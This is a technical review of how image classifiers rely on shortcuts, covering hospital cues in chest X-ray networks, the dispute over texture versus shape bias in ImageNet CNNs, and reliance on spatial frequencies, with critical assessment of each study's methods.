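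Swapping markers tests only whether a single prediction depended on the marker. A researcher can replace the Mount Sinai marker in one patient's X-ray with the NIH marker, change nothing else and rerun the same network. If the pneumonia score changes substantially, the prediction depended on the marker. Because the editing itself might change the score, the researcher should also try a different Mount Sinai marker as a control. An unchanged score would rule out the marker, but the prediction could still depend on the many other traces of the hospital that Dack and Dai found.

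#### Testing matched cases

Researchers can also compare patients from different hospitals who have the same diagnosis and severity, are of similar age and had the same type of scan. If the classifier's scores still differ consistently between hospitals, those characteristics cannot be the reason. This comparison requires detailed patient records, and Zech and colleagues name the lack of them as their main limitation.

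A simpler form of matching is to calculate the AUC within each hospital. If a network adds a fixed amount to every Mount Sinai score, the order of the patients within Mount Sinai stays the same, so the shortcut does not raise the AUC there. Anyone who reports a combined AUC from several hospitals should also report the AUC for each one. This would have revealed the shortcut in the worked example immediately, but it would not reveal a shortcut based on the department within a hospital.

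### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies confirm shortcuts at very different rates, partly because they test for different things. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) looked for two kinds of shortcut in a convolutional network that other researchers had trained on chest X-rays and their reports. They kept its weights fixed and attached 17 small classifiers, called probes, at successive depths. Earlier work with artificial shortcuts had found that confidence rises in late layers when the shortcut is a small object and in early layers when it is noise across the whole image.

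They had three set-ups and found a pattern consistent with a shortcut in one, no such pattern in another and an ambiguous result in the third:

| Disease | Suspected shortcut | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax (NIH) | Chest drain | Confidence rose late, as expected for an object |
| Enlarged heart (PadChest) | Scanner | No shortcut pattern |
| Pneumothorax (PadChest) | Scanner | Confidence rose early, but the cause is unclear |

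Confidence also rose late for pneumothorax without a drain, which weakens the drain result because the disease itself could produce the pattern. The two scanner results fit what Zech and colleagues found about unequal rates. In the PadChest training images, enlarged hearts were about equally common on both scanners (8.7% and 9.3%), while pneumothorax was nearly eight times as common on one as on the other. The possible shortcut appeared only for pneumothorax, where the rates differed. But one scanner had only four cases of pneumothorax in the test set, and its images also carried an "R" marker, so Pedersen and colleagues rightly leave the question open.

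Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *RoentMod*, found shortcuts in all four pretrained models they tested, but these involved other diseases rather than the hospital. They used an image generator to add one disease to real X-rays that showed no findings, and checked the models' predictions for diseases they had not added. Those predictions changed in every model. Since the weights stayed fixed and each patient served as their own comparison, this is a much more direct test than a drop in performance at other hospitals. But the generator often added an enlarged heart unintentionally. This happened in at least 35% of the images for every other disease they tried to add, so some of the supposedly mistaken predictions were correct.

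Covering parts of the image also gives mixed results. *Mask of Truth* (2025) reports that the AUCs of networks on masked images showed strong evidence of shortcut learning for chest X-rays but no sign of it for glaucoma, an eye disease. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) looked for shortcuts in the data rather than in a finished diagnostic network, using classifiers built to detect a single kind of shortcut. These classifiers could separate COVID-19 cases from the rest by sharpness and contrast in one of four data sets, and in none of the three that medical professionals had curated.

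The rate also depends on the detection method. *SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) applied 13 methods to the internal outputs of networks given chest X-rays, to look for traces of the patient's sex, age and race. Between five and eight of the methods gave a positive result, depending on the network and the trait. But three of the 13 always give a positive result, even on artificial data with no shortcut in it. Without those three, the count drops to between two and five out of ten. Even a correct positive result, like identifying the hospital, shows only that the information is present in the network, not that the diagnosis depends on it.

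*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) starts from the same imbalance that Zech and colleagues deliberately created. It treats a shortcut as a difference in disease rates between groups, such as patients with and without a chest drain, and adjusts the network's scores within each group as if the rates were equal. The adjustment worked much better than the alternatives in experiments on pneumothorax, but it requires knowing which group an image belongs to, and that information can be unreliable. Pedersen and colleagues inspected five NIH images by eye and found a drain in three that an automatic labeller had marked as having none.

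## Texture and shape in ImageNet classifiers

A network could recognise a cat by the outline of its body or the texture of its fur. In 2018, the usual view was that convolutional networks combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this with images that combined the outline of one category with the surface of another. They concluded that networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, mainly follow texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, rejected both that conclusion and the test behind it. Both groups altered images and recorded how trained networks responded, so the dispute is largely about how to measure what a network depends on.

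### The cue-conflict experiment

Geirhos and colleagues first tested networks on silhouettes and line drawings, which the networks recognised much less often than people did. But the networks had trained only on photographs, so they may have done worse because these kinds of images were unfamiliar. The researchers therefore wanted images that looked more like photographs but still separated shape from texture.

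The images were made with style transfer, which combines two images using a trained network. It takes the activations at each position from a photograph of an object, which preserves the layout. It also records how strongly each pair of filters responds together over the whole of a texture picture, which discards the layout (much as averaging did for the metal micrographs). It then adjusts the pixels of a new image until it matches both. For example, a photograph of a cat and a close-up of elephant skin produce a cat covered in wrinkled grey hide. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network with 50 layers, gave *Indian elephant* a probability of 63.9% for one such image.

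The source images were 48 textures and 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, in 16 everyday categories such as cat, car and bottle. Geirhos and colleagues used only images that all four of their networks classified correctly. For many manufactured objects, the "texture" image showed a group of them, such as rows of bottles. They made five images for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category, 1,280 in all. When calculating the results, they excluded the 80 images whose shape and texture came from the same category.

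Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise, and had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 category icons. The researchers asked them to choose the object they saw and told them there was no right or wrong answer. They converted the networks' answers from ImageNet's 1,000 categories to the same 16.

If *S* answers match the shape and *T* answers match the texture, then

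shape share = *S* / (*S* + *T*).

| | Shape share |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |
| ResNet-50 trained on stylised images | 81% |

For the last row, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. Texture then no longer predicted the category, and a ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape share much closer to that of people. It still reached 82.6% top-5 accuracy on ordinary photographs, meaning that the correct category was among its five highest scores 82.6% of the time. The standard network reached 92.9% there but only 16.4% on stylised images. The same architecture can therefore learn to favour either texture or shape, and Geirhos and colleagues attribute the preference for texture to the training data.

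In one control experiment, the researchers asked another ten people to ignore the shapes and name the textures, but these people still often named the shapes. In a second, the researchers created the conflict between shape and texture differently, by filling a silhouette with a texture and leaving the background white. The networks' preference for texture was weaker on these images, so the strength of that preference depends partly on how the images are made.

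### What the shape share leaves out

Shape share excludes answers that match neither the shape nor the texture category. Suppose a network classifies 1,000 cue-conflict images and gives the shape category for 100, the texture category for 150 and some other category for 750. Its shape share is 100 / (100 + 150) = 40%. A network with 400 shape answers and 600 texture answers also has a shape share of 40%, even though every answer matches one of the two cues.

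The shape share can also rise without any improvement in recognising shapes. If further training cuts the first network's texture answers from 150 to 50 and leaves its shape answers at 100, its shape share rises to 67%. The share also doesn't show how many answers matched either cue. Geirhos and colleagues plotted that proportion beside the shares, and noted that a substantial fraction of the images seemed hard for both people and networks.

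Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, show how much these omitted answers matter. They tested a range of ImageNet-trained convolutional networks on the cue-conflict images. When the networks could answer with any ImageNet category, they got the shape right 4% of the time on average and the texture 21%. When they could answer only with the benchmark's categories, the averages rose to 20% and 30%. The shape share calculated from these averages rose from 16% to 40%, with the same networks and images.

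People's high share of shape choices in the original experiment may also be partly due to textures they could not identify. When Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in each image, the participants named the shape correctly 78% of the time and the texture only 42%.

### BagNets and small patches

Networks that can detect only local detail provide separate evidence of its importance. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) replaced most of the 3 by 3 filters in ResNet-50 with 1 by 1 filters. In the resulting network, BagNet, each activation in the last convolutional layer depends on one small patch of the image. BagNet scores every patch for every category, averages each category's scores over all patches and chooses the category with the highest average, regardless of where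 the patches are.

BagNet reached a top-5 accuracy of 80.5% with patches of 17 by 17 pixels, about the same as AlexNet, and 87.6% with patches of 33 by 33 pixels. ImageNet classifiers usually take images of 224 by 224 pixels, so the larger patch covers about 2% of the image. Much of ImageNet can therefore be classified without knowing how the parts of an object fit together.

A BagNet's decisions are also easy to trace, because the score for the image is the average of the patch scores. Brendel and Bethge found that their networks often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because anglers in these photographs tend to hold up their catch. The fingers are a shortcut, like a chest drain in an X-ray, and can be seen directly in the patch scores.

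None of this proves that ordinary networks work the same way, so Brendel and Bethge looked for signs of the same strategy in them. When they scrambled photographs in a way that preserved VGG-16's texture statistics but broke up the overall shape, the network's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. Masking two distant parts of an image together also changed VGG-16's scores by about the sum of the changes from masking each part separately, as it would in a BagNet. Deeper networks, including ResNet-50, departed further from this pattern. The evidence for a BagNet-like strategy is therefore strong for VGG-16 but weaker for the networks that replaced it.

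The BagNet results also don't show what kind of local detail matters. A patch of 33 × 33 pixels can contain fur, but it can also contain a beak, an eye or a finger, which most people would call small shapes.

### Suppressing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues object to testing networks with a forced choice between texture and shape. A network may rely on the more conspicuous cue in an artificial image but on the other in ordinary photographs. The choice also leaves out colour.

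They also criticise the images and the procedure. Style transfer carries over colours and pieces of contour along with the texture, so an answer that matches the texture category may not be due to texture. It also spreads the texture over the background, so networks that add up local evidence receive more evidence of texture than of shape. People answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines, which may have nudged them towards shape.

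Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue in an ordinary photograph and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 50 photographs from each of the same 16 categories. To disrupt the overall shape, they cut each photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the tiles. To disrupt local shape as well, they used a 6 by 6 grid, with tiles about 37 pixels wide. They reduced texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but largely preserves strong edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale.

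Twenty people took part, and none saw more than one version of the same photograph. They chose from an alphabetical list of words instead of icons and could also click "not clear". The table gives accuracy on the altered photographs as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

| | Overall shape (3 × 3) | Local shape (6 × 6) | Texture | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
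| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |

The 6 by 6 shuffle reduced accuracy the most in every row, including the one for people. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape. A modern training procedure, with longer training and more random alteration of the training images, more than doubled the accuracy that ResNet-50 retained after this shuffle. But EfficientNet, another convolutional network with an elaborate training procedure, did slightly worse than the basic ResNet-50. CLIP came closest to people, at 75.8%. It is a transformer, a design that directly relates distant parts of an image, and it learned from captioned images.

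The basic ResNet-50 retained slightly less accuracy after smoothing than after the 3 by 3 shuffle. The 16 categories also make texture look less important than it is across ImageNet, because they are broad and Burgert and colleagues chose mostly photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence. On all 1,000 categories, which include many breeds of dog, the average retained accuracy was 62% after smoothing and 24% after the 6 by 6 shuffle. Shuffling still reduced accuracy more than smoothing did for 88% of categories. It had unusually little effect on categories such as corn, zebra, guacamole and stone wall, where a small piece looks much like the rest.

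### Photographs, medical images and remote sensing

Burgert and colleagues then applied the same alterations to ResNet-50 networks trained for other kinds of images. Because the data sets have different numbers of categories, they adjusted the scores for guessing:

retained accuracy = (altered − chance) / (original − chance).

With ten categories, for example, a fall from 90% to 50% gives (50 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 50%.

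On five collections of everyday photographs, shuffling reduced accuracy most, while smoothing and greyscale had little effect. Results varied more across the five medical data sets, which include stained tissue, blood cells and skin lesions. Removing colour sharply reduced accuracy on most of them but made no difference on chest X-rays, which are already greyscale. Smoothing had a moderate effect on tissue and blood cells but little on skin lesions or images of the retina.

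The remote sensing networks, which classify images of land taken from above, depended more on texture than the other two groups did. They were also sensitive to colour, and shuffling affected them less than it affected the networks for everyday photographs. This is plausible, since a field or a housing estate is a pattern with no fixed outline, and moving pieces around leaves the pattern largely intact.

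Differences in training exaggerate the contrast between the fields. Most of the networks for everyday photographs were pretrained on ImageNet, while the medical and remote sensing networks were trained from scratch. When Burgert and colleagues also trained the photograph networks from scratch, smoothing and greyscale hurt them more. When they pretrained the remote sensing networks on ImageNet, the damage from smoothing or removing colour fell by up to 20%. The overall pattern remained after these changes.

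### Unfamiliar images

A shuffled photograph is artificial, like the cue-conflict images that suppression was meant to avoid. Its tiles meet at straight seams, which might cause a network that has never seen them to fail. Burgert and colleagues tested this by copying the seams onto the unshuffled original as lines two pixels wide. The table gives the percentage of its accuracy that each network retained.

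| Network | Grid | Seams only | Shuffled tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 4 × 4 | 80.9% | 54.8% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 8 × 8 | 54.0% | 6.9% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 4 × 4 | 87.0% | 83.7% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 8 × 8 | 55.4% | 34.4% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 4 × 4 | 95.7% | 85.9% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 8 × 8 | 91.1% | 34.7% |

Shuffling caused larger losses than seams alone in every case, so Burgert and colleagues are right that seams cannot explain the whole effect, but they explain much of it for ResNet-50. With the 8 by 8 grid, the basic network lost 46 percentage points to seams alone, about half of the 93 it lost to shuffling. For the version with modern training, seams account for 45 of 66 points. The lines also interrupt some real contours, so these losses do not measure unfamiliarity alone. Still, the 27.6% for the basic ResNet-50 in the earlier table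 probably overstates its dependence on local shape, although there was no seam control for that 6 by 6 grid.

Burgert and colleagues also used image statistics to check that shuffling leaves texture intact. They report a texture score of 1.000 for shuffled images, the same as for the originals. However, their formula caps the score at 1, so it would be 1.000 no matter how much fine detail the seams from shuffling add.

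Modern training often includes erasing rectangles from images or pasting in rectangles from other images. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that this could help a network cope with shuffled tiles. It doesn't seem to have made ResNet-50 tolerant of dense seams, since both versions retained about 55% with the seams of the 8 by 8 grid, but it may have helped in other ways. Retraining networks on shuffled photographs, as Makino and colleagues did with blurred mammograms, would show how much of the loss comes from unfamiliarity and how much from missing information.

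### Where local shape ends and texture begins

The two groups use "texture" differently. For Geirhos and colleagues, a texture is an image region whose statistics are the same throughout, and they accept that it can contain small shapes. Burgert and colleagues use the term for repetitive patterns and fine surface detail, and count the contours of parts as local shape. A network that recognises rows of bottles by the neck of a single bottle uses texture by the first definition and local shape by the second.

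The shuffle does not distinguish between these possibilities either. A BagNet with 33-pixel patches cannot use the overall shape at all. After a 6 by 6 shuffle, only about 2% of its possible patch positions lie entirely inside one tile, compared with about 43% after a 3 by 3 shuffle. The BagNet would therefore probably do much worse after the finer shuffle, as ResNet-50 did, whether its patches contained fur or eyes.

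The comparison with smoothing is also uneven. In the researchers' measurements, smoothing with nearly the same filter settings left 52% of the texture in place, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape. Smoothing would therefore do less damage even if the network depended equally on texture and shape. A fair comparison would remove equal amounts of each, to the extent that they can be measured on the same scale.

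The two papers therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. Both support the view that a conventionally trained ResNet-50 depends heavily on local evidence, and that different training can change this. They disagree about whether that evidence is mostly surface detail or mostly small parts. The smoothing result is evidence against surface detail being the main cue for broad categories, because the network kept about 80% of its accuracy after smoothing removed roughly half of that detail. It does not establish that the network uses parts instead.

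### Results from other measures

Kim and colleagues tried to avoid both conflicting cues and shuffled photographs. They made one set of images that contain only white contours on black, and another that contain only rearranged patches from inside an object. Instead of counting correct answers, they recorded the rank *rᵢ* of the correct category among the network's scores for image *i*. Over *N* images, the network's sensitivity to a cue is

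(1/*r*₁ + 1/*r*₂ + … + 1/*rₙ*) / *N*, with *n* = *N*.

If the correct category ranks first, second and hundredth on three images, the sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.01) / 3 ≈ 0.50. Kim and colleagues report shape and texture sensitivity separately, which distinguishes a network that is poor at both from one that is good at both. They also divide each sensitivity by the sum of the two to get a preference. For a standard ResNet-50, the preference for texture was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images.

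That near-even balance depends on the choice of images. The contour set contains ten categories with distinctive shapes, such as hourglass, and the texture set contains ten others with distinctive surfaces, such as strawberry. Kim and colleagues chose them because people and networks could recognise them. If they had chosen textures that were harder to recognise, the same network would have appeared to prefer shape.

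They also checked whether each measure showed more preference for shape after training meant to encourage it. Theirs did, while the one by Burgert and colleagues often did not. This test is fair only if such training makes networks use shape more, which *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?* (2023) gives reason to doubt. It found that networks trained on stylised images learned to ignore style, but that their preference for shape came mainly from local detail. A shape share of 81% therefore does not prove that a network recognises whole outlines.

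*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tests more directly whether networks use whole shapes. An image generator made sets of 16 square pieces that form, for example, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. Because both images contain the same pieces, a network cannot tell the animals apart from the content of the pieces alone. It gets credit only if it identifies both. With nine categories, guessing would succeed on one pair in 81, or 1.2%.

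ResNet-50 scored 16.7% and the three BagNets between 1.4% and 5.5%, while the best networks, all transformers, scored close to human level. Training on stylised images greatly raised the shape share but had little or no effect on this score. Across 86 networks, the two measures had a correlation of 0.64, so each accounts for only about 41% of the variation in the other. ResNet-50's low score is consistent with the view that it depends mostly on local evidence, but the anagrams look like paintings, and their unfamiliar style may also have lowered the score.

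Another approach examines the network's units instead of its answers. In *On the Relationship Between Double Descent of CNNs and Shape/Texture Bias*, Iwase, Takahashi and colleagues (2025) estimated how many units in the last convolutional layer encode shape and how many encode texture by comparing each unit's activations on pairs of images with the same shape or the same texture. In their main experiment, they scrambled a fifth of the training labels in CIFAR-10. The shape estimate fell and rose with the error on test images during the first 41 passes through the training data, but the relation then disappeared. It was also weak on a similar data set with 100 categories. The estimate can therefore depend on when training stops. It also measures what the units encode, which the final layer may not fully use.

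Whether reliance on texture is a fault depends on the task. Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, compared a standard network with one whose filters take in a wider area, which encourages the use of shape. They trained only a new final layer on each network for each data set. Taking in a wider area raised accuracy on sketches from 54.5% to 57.6% but cut it on dog breeds from 71.5% to 45.0%.

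Sawada and colleagues also propose predicting such results from the images alone, by smoothing each image and measuring how similar it remains to the original. Sketches scored 0.999 and dogs 0.699, as expected if dog images have more texture to lose. But a collection containing only textures scored 0.709, almost the same as dogs, and the network with wider filters did no worse on it than the standard one (46.8% against 46.6%). The large loss on dog breeds must therefore have a cause that the smoothing score does not capture.

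## Spatial frequencies that people cannot see

Blurring an image weakens its rapid changes in brightness and leaves the slow ones. Spatial frequency measures how rapid a change is, so researchers can use it to specify exactly what they remove. They can also isolate variation that people barely notice and test whether a network depends on it.

### Slow and rapid changes in a row of pixels

Each pixel in the row below has a brightness between 0 (black) and 255 (white). The row is the sum of a slow part, which falls and rises once, and a rapid part, which switches between 3 and −3.

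| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow part | 120 | 114 | 100 | 86 | 80 | 86 | 100 | 114 |
| Rapid part | 3 | −3 | 3 | −3 | 3 | −3 | 3 | −3 |
| Row | 123 | 111 | 103 | 83 | 83 | 83 | 103 | 111 |

The slow part completes one cycle across the row and the rapid part completes four, so their spatial frequencies are one and four cycles per image. The average brightness, 100, has a frequency of zero.

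A person would mostly see a dip from light to dark and back and would probably miss the rapid part, because it changes each pixel so little. But a filter with the weights 1, −2 and 1 responds more strongly to the rapid part, giving 3 + 6 + 3 = 12 over its first three pixels, compared with 120 − 228 + 100 = −8 over those of the slow part.

### Splitting an image in two

An image varies in two directions, so each of its frequencies has a horizontal and a vertical component. The Fourier transform, written F, converts an image *x* of *n* by *n* pixels into an array *z* of *n* by *n* entries, one for each frequency. Each entry is a complex number that gives the strength of a wave and the position of its peaks. The average brightness is at the centre of the array, and frequency increases with distance from the centre.

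Haohan Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, split this array at a radius *r*. They copied the entries within *r* of the centre into one array and the rest into another, filled the gaps with zeros and inverted the transform:

*z* = F(*x*) = *z*_low + *z*_high

*x*_low = F⁻¹(*z*_low) and *x*_high = F⁻¹(*z*_high)

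Since every entry goes into exactly one of the two arrays, *x*_low + *x*_high = *x*. The procedure runs separately on the red, green and blue channels of a colour image. For 32-by-32 CIFAR-10 images and *r* = 12, the low-frequency image keeps about 43% of the entries.

### Images recognised from their high frequencies

Haohan Wang and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. They then split test images into low- and high-frequency versions at *r* = 12 and highlighted eight cases in which the network classified the original and the high-frequency version correctly but the low-frequency version wrongly. To people, the low-frequency images look almost identical to the originals, while the high-frequency ones are barely perceptible.

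These eight cases are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers selected them. With ten categories, a network that guessed on high-frequency images would get a tenth of them right. It would also get the low-frequency versions of some of those images wrong, so researchers searching a large test set would find eight examples even if the network were guessing.

The paper's experiment on object detection is more convincing. A detector trained on ordinary photographs scored 35.6% on whole images, 27.5% on low-frequency images and 10.7% on high-frequency ones. A detector has to find each object as well as name it, so it could hardly reach 10.7% by guessing. On 1,684 of the 5,000 photographs, it detected some objects better in the low-frequency version, and the researchers could not see why.

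High frequencies contain useful information. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, trained and tested networks on ImageNet photographs filtered to keep only their highest frequencies. The networks exceeded 50% accuracy across 1,000 categories, using patterns nearly invisible to people. Others exceeded 30% on low-frequency images that looked like blobs of colour. Each network was tested on the same kind of image it was trained on, so unfamiliar images did not distort the results. But like the retraining experiments on mammograms, this experiment measures what information the images contain rather than what an ordinary network uses.

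Haohan Wang and colleagues also trained networks on one part of each image but tested them on whole images. The table gives the networks' test accuracy.

| Radius *r* | Trained on low frequencies | Trained on high frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61.7% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 71.5% | 9.2% |
| 12 | 75.2% | 10.0% |
| 16 | 77.1% | 12.8% |

They conclude that what a network learns from low frequencies generalises much better. But a whole image differs far more from its high-frequency part than from its low-frequency part, so the networks in the right-hand column might have failed because the test images were unfamiliar. The result from Yin and colleagues makes this likely.

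### The frequencies that people use

The paper assumes that people perceive only the low-frequency part of an image. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) asked 14 people to classify grey, low-contrast photographs with noise added in one band of frequencies at a time. Noise did the most harm in a middle band, at about 28 to 56 cycles per image, and much less at higher or lower frequencies. The 76 networks they tested were sensitive to a band two to four times as wide, counted in doublings of frequency, which extended beyond the human band in both directions.

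These photographs were 224 pixels wide. A CIFAR-10 image is too small to contain a horizontal or vertical wave of 28 cycles, so the band does not apply to it directly. The general claim that networks use frequencies people ignore still holds, with the correction that some of those frequencies are low.

Removing fine detail can make a network behave more like a person. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) blurred test images without retraining the networks. They measured whether networks and people made errors on the same images, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Blurring raised a large transformer's score from 0.28 to 0.37, compared with 0.43 between people. Its accuracy fell from 78% to 72%, the human average. This match in accuracy may explain part of the improvement, since a network that makes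 far fewer errors than people cannot share most of theirs.

Most of the other models that Wolff and colleagues tested, including convolutional networks, also became more like people. Blurring alone gave a standard ResNet-101 a shape share of 0.80 on cue-conflict images. Newer convolutional networks may already depend less on fine detail, as ConvNeXtV2 seemed to in the smoothing test by Burgert and colleagues.

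### Shuffled labels

A network can reach almost perfect accuracy on training images with randomly shuffled labels, which it can only do by memorising them. Haohan Wang and colleagues asked why a network that can memorise learns general patterns at all. They hypothesise that low frequencies relate most reliably to the true labels, so the network learns them first and adds high frequencies later. Shuffling the labels destroys that relation, and the network then treats all frequencies alike.

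To test this, they trained one ResNet-18 on true labels and another on shuffled ones. The second needed 300 passes through the training data to reach an accuracy comparable to the first network's after 100. During training, they also measured each network's accuracy on low-frequency versions of the training images. At *r* = 4, the network with true labels reached about 40% after one pass, while the one with shuffled labels learned hardly anything from these low frequencies at any point.

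The experiment therefore shows that true labels lead a network to learn more from low frequencies. It provides less support for the claim that shuffled labels make a network treat all frequencies alike. A network that has memorised exact images might fail whenever a large part of an image is missing, whatever the frequency of that part. Testing both networks on high-frequency images and on random selections of frequencies would help distinguish between these explanations.

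Networks don't always learn low frequencies first. In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Shunxin Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) generated four artificial data sets, each with one category confined to a single frequency band. ResNet-18 learned that category first in all four, even when that band was the highest. This fits the more general idea that a network first learns whatever separates the categories most easily, which in photographs may often be a low frequency.

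### Accuracy against robustness

An adversarial attack slightly changes an image to make a network misclassify it. A network is robust if such changes do not alter its answers. Haohan Wang and colleagues argue that a network's use of high frequencies forces a trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

They assume that people see only low frequencies, so an image and its low-frequency version have the same correct label. They also assume that the network labels these two versions differently for at least one image. If the network classifies that image correctly, it must misclassify the low-frequency version. The network therefore cannot be both accurate and robust on this image if an attacker is allowed a change large enough to remove the high frequencies.

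The conclusion follows, but it is weak. It applies only to images on which the network's answer changes and to attacks large enough to remove all the high frequencies. It does not establish how much average accuracy a network would have to lose to become robust. The assumption about human vision is also doubtful, as the noise experiment showed.

The researchers also tested the idea by smoothing the filters in a trained network's first layer, adding to each weight a multiple of the weights around it. This makes the filters less sensitive to high frequencies. At the strongest setting, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 85.6% to 63.1%, while accuracy under a standard attack rose from 0.3% to 8.6%. Both changes are in the predicted direction, but smoothing alone gave very little protection. The 8.6% is still below the 10% expected from guessing, whereas training on attacked images gave 40.3%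 under the same attack and 70.7% on unaltered images.

*Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) provides a much better test of whether frequencies determine robustness. The researchers started with convolutional networks from earlier work, some of them unusually robust, that had been trained to imitate activity in the human visual system. Networks that relied more on the 28-to-56-cycle band were more robust, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

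Shao and colleagues then trained new networks to favour that band by scrambling the other frequencies in 30% or 50% of the training images. These networks relied more on the band but were less robust than ordinary ones. Training networks to favour the lowest frequencies changed which frequencies they relied on far more than imitating the brain had, but improved robustness only modestly. So although reliance on the middle band predicted robustness almost perfectly in the first group of networks, it did not cause it.

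Frequency content can also be a poor guide to how networks handle ordinary image damage such as fog. Yin and colleagues found that training on noisy or adversarial images made networks better at handling noise but worse with fog and low contrast, which mostly affect low frequencies. When they trained on artificial noise with the same frequency content as fog, accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%.

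### Small sets of frequencies for single categories

The experiments above divide images into wide frequency bands. Shunxin Wang and colleagues instead looked for frequency shortcuts, small sets of frequencies that a network uses to recognise a particular category. They used ImageNet-10, a ten-category subset of ImageNet.

For each category, they removed each frequency on its own from all the category's images and ranked the frequencies by how much the network's loss rose. Loss is the error that training tries to reduce, and it rises as the network gives the correct category a lower probability. They then reduced every test image to the top 5% of these frequencies and ran it through the network. They considered a category to have a shortcut if the network recognised many of its reduced images and also assigned many images from other categories to it.

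| Network and category | Recognised from whole images | Recognised from top 5% | Other images assigned to this category, top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, zebra | 96% | 80% | 11.8% |
| ResNet-18, container ship | 94% | 54% | 18.9% |
| ResNet-18 with stylised images, Siamese cat | 96% | 98% | 54.7% |
| ResNet-50, airliner | 90% | 54% | 22.0% |
| VGG-16, container ship | 96% | 70% | 42.0% |

Many categories had no such set. None of the six networks in this experiment recognised any wagons from the category's top 5%. Larger networks did not always avoid shortcuts. ResNet-50 recognised only 16% of zebras from their top 5%, but it appeared to have a shortcut for airliners that ResNet-18 lacked.

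The method was partly a response to *Frequency Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (2022), an earlier workshop paper by the same four researchers. They now say that their earlier algorithm's results depended heavily on the order in which it removed frequencies. For example, if a network can recognise a zebra from either of two frequencies, the algorithm discards the first one it tests, because the other is still enough, and then has to keep the second.

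Restoring each frequency before removing the next one solves this problem but creates another. Removing only A or only B does no harm, so both rank low even though the network needs one of them. In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) developed a faster search that could handle all of ImageNet. It found shortcuts in both convolutional networks and transformers that the one-at-a-time ranking had missed.

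### Results on other images

To find out how shortcuts affect performance on other images, Shunxin Wang and colleagues collected 700 images in styles such as cartoons, sketches and sculptures. They matched each original category with a related one. For example, fishing vessels replaced container ships, and horses replaced zebras, so a network had to label a horse "zebra" to be correct.

ResNet-18's average accuracy fell from 92% to 36.7%. It classified only 2.9% of the horses correctly, but 42.9% of the fishing vessels. The researchers attribute the result for horses to the model's reliance on stripes. They warn that a shortcut that still works on new images can create an illusion of generalisation.

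The warning is reasonable, but these results are weak evidence for it. All six networks scored below 6% on horses, including those with little sign of a zebra shortcut. Horses are also different animals from zebras, so a low score need not indicate a shortcut. The researchers also say that tabby cats, which replaced Siamese cats, scored above average, but their figures show this for only one of the six networks, by less than half a percentage point. ResNet-18's best category was fire trucks, for which they had found no shortcut.

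The 2025 study instead compared results on several existing test sets. It found that frequency shortcuts could help when the new images kept most of their texture, but hurt performance on artistic renditions. A test set therefore reveals this kind of shortcut only if it changes the texture, much as data from a new hospital reveals a scanner shortcut only if the hospital uses different scanners.

### Predicting an output without explaining it

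Photographs reduced to 5% of their frequencies are unlike anything in the networks' training data, and a network may assign most such images to one category by default. A network that classified every reduced image as a Siamese cat would recognise 100% of the cats and misclassify 100% of the rest. High rates of both are the test's criterion for a shortcut, so this default would be counted as one. The 54.7% in the table may partly reflect such a default. Repeating the test with random sets of frequencies of the same size would show how often the network assigns images to that category regardless of which frequencies are kept.

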